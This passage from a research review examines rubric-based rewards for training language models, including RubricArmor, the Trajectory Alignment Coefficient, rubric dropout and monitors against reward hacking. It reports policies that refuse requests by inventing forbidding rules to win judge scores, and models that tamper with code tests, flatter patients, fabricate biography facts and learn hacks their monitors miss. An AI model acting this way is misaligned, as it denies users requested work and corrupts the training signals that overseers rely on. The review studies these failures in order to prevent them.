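If someone applied RL-XAR to these reviews, it would search for rubrics that favour the version the editors usually liked less. A judge that prefers a machine's text may be responding to surface polish, as with the paper sections, or the machine's text may be better. Only people who know the work can tell which, by comparing the two versions.

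### Disagreement between experts

Practitioners don't always agree with one another. In OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 test based on tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compared finished work without knowing who had produced it. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

The automated grader comes close to the experts on this measure, but its disagreements with them can affect training very differently from their disagreements with each other. Random differences between experts' judgements tend to average out over many updates. A grader that always gives a little extra credit for length makes the same error every time, and the optimiser will exploit it. A grader that agrees with experts 66% of the time can therefore do more harm than a second expert who agrees no more often.

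Experts also lose some control over which criteria matter most, because a criterion that every attempt meets, or that none does, cancels out of the advantages. Scale Labs found that this happens to many important criteria, and that the criteria on which attempts differ are not necessarily the ones humans weighted most heavily. Its method, POW3R, keeps the human weights as the goal but gives more weight during training to criteria that distinguish the current attempts. POW3R did better in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it can temporarily make a minor criterion count for more than its author intended.

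### What the expertise costs

Mercor advertises pay of $110 to $250 an hour for physicians. At those rates, Rezaei and colleagues' 1,864 science rubrics would cost about $205,000 to $466,000 if each took an hour to write. Their advantage over rubrics from o3-mini was 2.1 points. The price may be reasonable for a company that spends far more on computation, but it explains why developers look for ways to use less of an expert's time.

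Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, propose consulting experts only when the reward stops being reliable. They train on a proxy reward until over-optimisation begins, then collect new expert comments on a small number of outputs and update the proxy.

But a little of an expert's time may be nearly useless. Li and colleagues had an AI agent build benchmarks with different amounts of direction from researchers. One benchmark tested whether a model could tell if a paper's authors had answered a reviewer's objection. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version built from a one-sentence brief and 65.9 on the version built from a detailed specification and a hand-picked list of sources. The lower score is better here because a benchmark that models already pass isn't very informative. Both versions had passed a language model's quality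 checks. For the solver models in the agent's own loop, the one-sentence brief had made little difference compared with no direction. Difficulty isn't the same as quality, but the result suggests that a short consultation with a practitioner may not improve a checker much.

Much of the evidence that practitioners' criteria train better models comes from companies that sell expertise. Surge AI's researchers argue for experts' rubrics in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and Chen, 2026). On its website, Surge AI compares its own training gains with a 6.7-point gain that Meta reported for a method using synthetic rubrics. The figures come from separate studies, so other differences between the studies could explain any difference in the gains. Scale AI has adapted Rubrics as Rewards for legal work, with criteria such as whether an answer correctly applies a particular section of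 the West Virginia tax code. Scale AI can profit from both human-written and machine-written rubrics, so its commercial interest doesn't clearly favour either.

The distinction between human and machine rubrics is also becoming less clear. A contractor may submit criteria written by a language model as her own, so a study meant to compare the two may partly be comparing machine rubrics with each other. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend having Rubricon draft the rubrics and experts always review and improve them. That would save a lot of time, but reviewers tend to accept what they are given. The physicians who reviewed Nagar and colleagues' generated rubrics added almost nothing, and noticed serious omissions only after they read what the trained model wrote.

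## Finding and repairing gaps before and during training

A bad answer with a high score can reveal an unnoticed omission in the rubric. Some methods search for such answers before training, while others change the reward or monitor the policy's behaviour during training. Many of these methods are useful for correcting checker errors or slowing exploitation, but they don't add a criterion to the rubric that nobody thought of.

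### Attacking the rubric before training

If a user asks for the capital of France, a generated rubric may check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris and places it in Asia then earns full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use this example to introduce RubricArmor, a system that looks for such answers and repairs the rubric before any policy trains on it. Each round has five steps:

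1. A language model, the attacker, reads the task and the rubric. It writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion and still fail the task, and it states what is wrong with the answer.
2. The checker grades the answer. The attack fails unless the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the scores, decides whether the stated fault is really there and does substantial harm.
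4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault.
5. The checker grades the same answer again. The system accepts the new rubric only if the answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds the change justified.

There are at most seven rounds, and the process ends early after three in a row without an accepted change.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote straight from the question favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, and those of the best competing method 74.0%. Accuracy was lower when the attacker didn't write out a deliberately bad answer: 71.7% when it only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote an answer that met the rubric but wasn't meant to be bad.

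They then trained three small language models on 2,000 real user questions. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. The trained models also did better on HealthBench-Hard. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 28.9 to 32.2, its completeness score from 13.6 to 18.4, and its accuracy from 21.4 to 23.8, though two competing methods raised accuracy more.

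RubricArmor can supply a missing criterion when the language model can recognise an error, such as a wrong location for Paris, but did not list it. But the attacker, the quality judge, the repair model and the reviewer are all the same language model, so they have the same gaps in knowledge. If the model wrongly rates the McRoberts manoeuvre as good advice for a woman giving birth without help, the attacker is unlikely to offer that advice as a fault, and the quality judge would probably dismiss the objection if it did. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the rubric. A practitioner could take over the third step, but the researchers did not try this.

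### Comparing a reward's ranking with an expert's

An expert can also reveal a gap by ranking examples of behaviour, without writing any criteria. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare such a ranking with the one that a reward function gives. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

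Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward function rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only for the expert. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change it. Neither does the safe shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described, if the trips start from the same situations.

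Isele and colleagues' reward for crossing an intersection gave 0.8 points for a safe crossing, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for a crash. An expert would rank these three outcomes in the same order, so all three pairs agree and the coefficient is 1. If we add a car that crashes on one crossing in ten, its average return is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times (-10.1) = -0.29$.

| Behaviour | Average return | Rank by return | Expert's rank |
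|---|---|---|---|
| Always crosses safely | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Stays parked | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes on one crossing in ten | −0.29 | 2 | 3 |
| Always crashes | −10.1 | 4 | 4 |

Five of the six pairs agree and one doesn't, so the coefficient falls to $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. Muslimani and colleagues give a similar driving example with the same result.

The example also shows that the coefficient can be perfect when the collision penalty is far too small. If the penalty were 17.1 points instead of 10, the parked car and the car that crashes one time in ten would tie, giving a coefficient of $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5} = 0.91$. With a penalty of 18, the coefficient would be 1. Yet a standard of 2,000 kilometres per collision requires a penalty of about 180,000, and an expert who watches a few trips can't detect that error.

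The coefficient is better than a rubric at revealing an omitted criterion, because the expert can prefer one trip to another without being able to say why. If she ranks a smooth trip above a jerky one and the reward function gives them the same return, the tie lowers the coefficient. The designer can then see that something is missing, though not what. The method works only if the trips differ in the quality the designer left out, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied behaviour, for instance from policies trained with different rewards.

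They tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. The 11 participants knew reinforcement learning, and the task was the food and water game in which most of Booth and colleagues' participants had made mistakes. Each participant saw a ranking of 12 examples of behaviour and chose between two reward functions in each of several rounds. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. Adding a chart of the rankings raised this to 95%. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the workload 3.19 without the coefficient and 1.96 with it.

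No expert took part in this study. The ranking came from the game's true measure of success, so it was complete and free of mistakes. The participants also chose between finished reward functions instead of writing one.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven specialists each tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers played the domain expert and chose the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips. The specialists saw 15 of these pairs and the returns that their weights gave to each clip, but only six of them also saw the coefficient.

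Policies trained with those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Tuning was also slow. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume the eight measurements are enough to represent the aim. This assumption rules out a missing criterion, so the study tests only whether the coefficient helps people find the right weights.

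To avoid manual tuning, they also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, these models captured differences in driving style better than models trained with the usual method of learning from preferences. A learned reward may pick up a quality that nobody named, but only if the model's inputs contain some information about it.

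### Hiding part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every update. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a method from Scale AI, leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step but always keeps at least three criteria. The checker scores all 16 attempts at a question on the same remaining criteria so that the scores are comparable.

Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on the medical and scientific parts of RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run, graded the models' answers on two other collections, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest model on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600.

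| Test | Parameters | Full rubric | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA | 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA | 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA | 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

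Dropout mainly slowed the decline. On ResearchQA, the largest model peaked at 67.5% with the full rubric and 69.8% with half of it hidden, and both runs then lost more than 16 points. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have produced a better model than training to the end with dropout. But the training reward does not show when the peak has passed, so a developer would need another signal, such as the self-internalisation gap or occasional grading by an expensive judge.

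Hiding 60% of the medical rubric gave a slightly worse result than hiding nothing. POW3R, the method that gives more weight to criteria on which attempts differ, also did slightly worse than hiding nothing, although Yang, Guo and colleagues used a simplified version. Almost every figure comes from a single training run.

The likely reason dropout helps is that it makes the reward for a narrow exploit less reliable. Let $u$ be an attempt's lead over its group in weighted points, and $\delta_k$ its lead on criterion $k$ alone. If the checker hides each criterion with probability $f$, the lead has

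$$\text{average } (1-f)\,u \quad\text{and}\quad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose one answer leads by 5 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. If the checker hides half the criteria, both leads average 2.5 points. The first lead has a standard deviation of 2.5 and the second only 1.1, so training gets a steadier signal for the broadly better answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

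Repeated criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, they are all hidden only one time in eight. Hiding them as a block raises this to one in two. In a comparison at the same overall hiding rate, hiding similar criteria together improved Claude's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Dropout cannot supply an omitted criterion, because every random subset of the rubric lacks it too. It also doesn't remove bad criteria, but only makes them count less often. For example, one RubricHub question is about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two uses each of two technical names for the injury. A physician would be unlikely to judge an answer that way.

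### Penalising what a monitor flags

A monitor is a second check that looks for reward hacking instead of grading the work. When it flags an attempt, the designer can subtract points or leave the attempt out of the training update. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested monitors in three public environments, where the small language model Qwen3-4B learned to tamper with the tests for its code, flatter patients in a medical chat, and fill biographies with false facts.

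The medical chat simulates a checker biased towards agreement. Each question includes the patient's own guess at the diagnosis, which is right half the time. An answer earns 1 point if it matches a physician's reference answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. Always agreeing earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ on average, so a model that ignores the patient's guess has to be right about three quarters of the time to do better. A less accurate model scores higher by always agreeing, even though a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one that agrees with the patient.

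Wong and colleagues used two kinds of monitor, a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity) and a language model given a general description of reward hacking. Simply penalising flagged attempts often failed, because the policy learned to produce hacks that the monitor missed. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate, because random errors have no pattern for the policy to learn.

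Wong and colleagues got better results when they made the monitors flag more attempts, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and used a stronger language model. With the probe, they also dropped the flagged attempts instead of penalising them. Flattery in the medical chat then fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the language model, to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole, while accuracy hardly changed. In the biographies, the improved language-model monitor cut the rate of hacking by 86.2 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9.

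Using easy problems instead of hard ones also helped in coding runs without a monitor, reducing the share that learned the exploit from 100% to 60%. This fits Prime Intellect's finding that a model picks up an exploit sooner when it can't improve its score legitimately.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at ICLR 2026, also uses a coding environment and a medical chat that rewards flattery. It compares penalties and negative rewards with inoculation prompting, which requests the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt so that the model doesn't learn to do it without being asked. The best methods matched the performance of models trained without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking, but results varied between runs. According to the ICML 2026 abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, better monitors reduced hacking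 in the chat and the biographies from 70–100% to 0%. The later version omits that claim and reports that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what the hack was and could measure it. Flattery is also a familiar fault that a general description of reward hacking can cover. A contract drafted under the wrong state's law is different because it doesn't look like cheating. A monitor would pass it unless someone had written down that the governing law matters, in which case the contract rubric could include that criterion too.

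### Stronger judges

Replacing a weak checker with a stronger one reduced false credit in the medical experiments. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) asked whether it helps if the judge reasons at length before scoring. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores from 0 to 9, some with written reasoning and some without. They then used these judges to train other models.

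Policies trained with judges that didn't reason showed the pattern Gao and colleagues had found, in which the training score rises while the standard's score falls. Policies trained with reasoning judges did very well by the standard, even when the judge had only 4 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its score directly did much worse, and giving such judges rubrics from the standard model did not fix the problem. On a fixed set of answers, however, the reasoning judges had agreed with the standard only slightly more often than the other judges.

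Reading the answers showed that the policies had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a rule that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. The standard model gave these answers high scores, although Liu and colleagues had added safeguards against answers written to fool it. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training, also rated them highly. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several leading models.

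This was checker error, since the standard model's instructions were to value helpfulness and following the user's request. Any user who had asked for a story and received a refusal would have noticed the error. A stronger judge can follow the stated criteria more closely, until the policy finds an error the judge still makes. It may also check the governing law without being told to, if it knows enough law and has room to use its own judgement. But a judge that applies a rubric item by item gives no points for what it notices outside the rubric.

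### Reading the highest-scoring outputs

Practitioners can find missing criteria by reading what the policy writes. A review routine built on this could work as follows:

1. At regular intervals, select the policy's highest-scoring outputs, together with some chosen at random and some with low scores.
2. Have a practitioner read them without the rubric or the scores and decide whether she would accept each one as finished work.
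3. When she rejects an output, ask her to name the fault and explain what harm it could do.
4. Look for a criterion that covers the fault. If there is one, correct the checker or the wording. If there isn't, write one, and ask whether the fault calls for an absence criterion.
5. Grade the rejected outputs again, along with outputs that she accepted. Keep the new criterion only if it lowers the scores of the bad ones and leaves the good ones alone.
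6. Return to a version of the policy from before the fault spread, and continue training with the revised rubric.

Reviewers read high-scoring outputs first because training makes similar outputs more common. A random sample of outputs can show a decline in quality unrelated to the score. Low-scoring outputs may include good work that the checker rejects, such as a correct software patch whose function has an unexpected name.

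*Doctor-R1* (2025) describes training a model to question patients while people read about 50 high-reward conversations a day. Early on, they found that the model was repeating expressions of sympathy that raised its empathy score but told the patient very little. This was not a controlled experiment, because the developers did not train another model without the reviews. Someone without medical training could also have spotted the repeated sympathy.

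There is better evidence that practitioners notice omissions when they read outputs. The physicians in Nagar and colleagues' study did so, but the study ended before anyone trained on a corrected rubric. Sundin and colleagues fed a chemist's ratings back into the reward, though they evaluated the resulting molecules with a predictor rather than in a laboratory. Rezaei and colleagues added criteria during training and measured a benefit, but a language model read the outputs instead of a practitioner. RubricArmor includes a version of the test in the fifth step, also with language models in every role.

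The complete routine remains untested. None of these teams trained one policy with practitioners' reviews and an otherwise identical one without them, then asked other practitioners to compare the results blind. Such an experiment would also show whether the reviews are worth their cost. Reviewing 50 outputs a day at five minutes each would take a little over four hours and cost roughly $460 to $1,040 at the rates Mercor advertises for physicians.

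Fifty outputs are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a fault occurs in a share $p$ of outputs, the chance that 50 randomly chosen outputs include it is $1-(1-p)^{50}$. That is 92% for a fault in 1 in 20 outputs, 39% for 1 in 100, and 5% for 1 in 1,000. Selecting high-scoring outputs makes a fault more likely to appear only if the fault raises the score.

Practitioners also can't find some faults by inspection. A chemist can reject a molecule that no laboratory could make, but she can't see that a plausible one is toxic, and a maintainer may approve a patch that fails on inputs nobody tried. To find these faults, somebody has to run the program, make and test the molecule, or follow up the patient, and then add what they learn to the reward.
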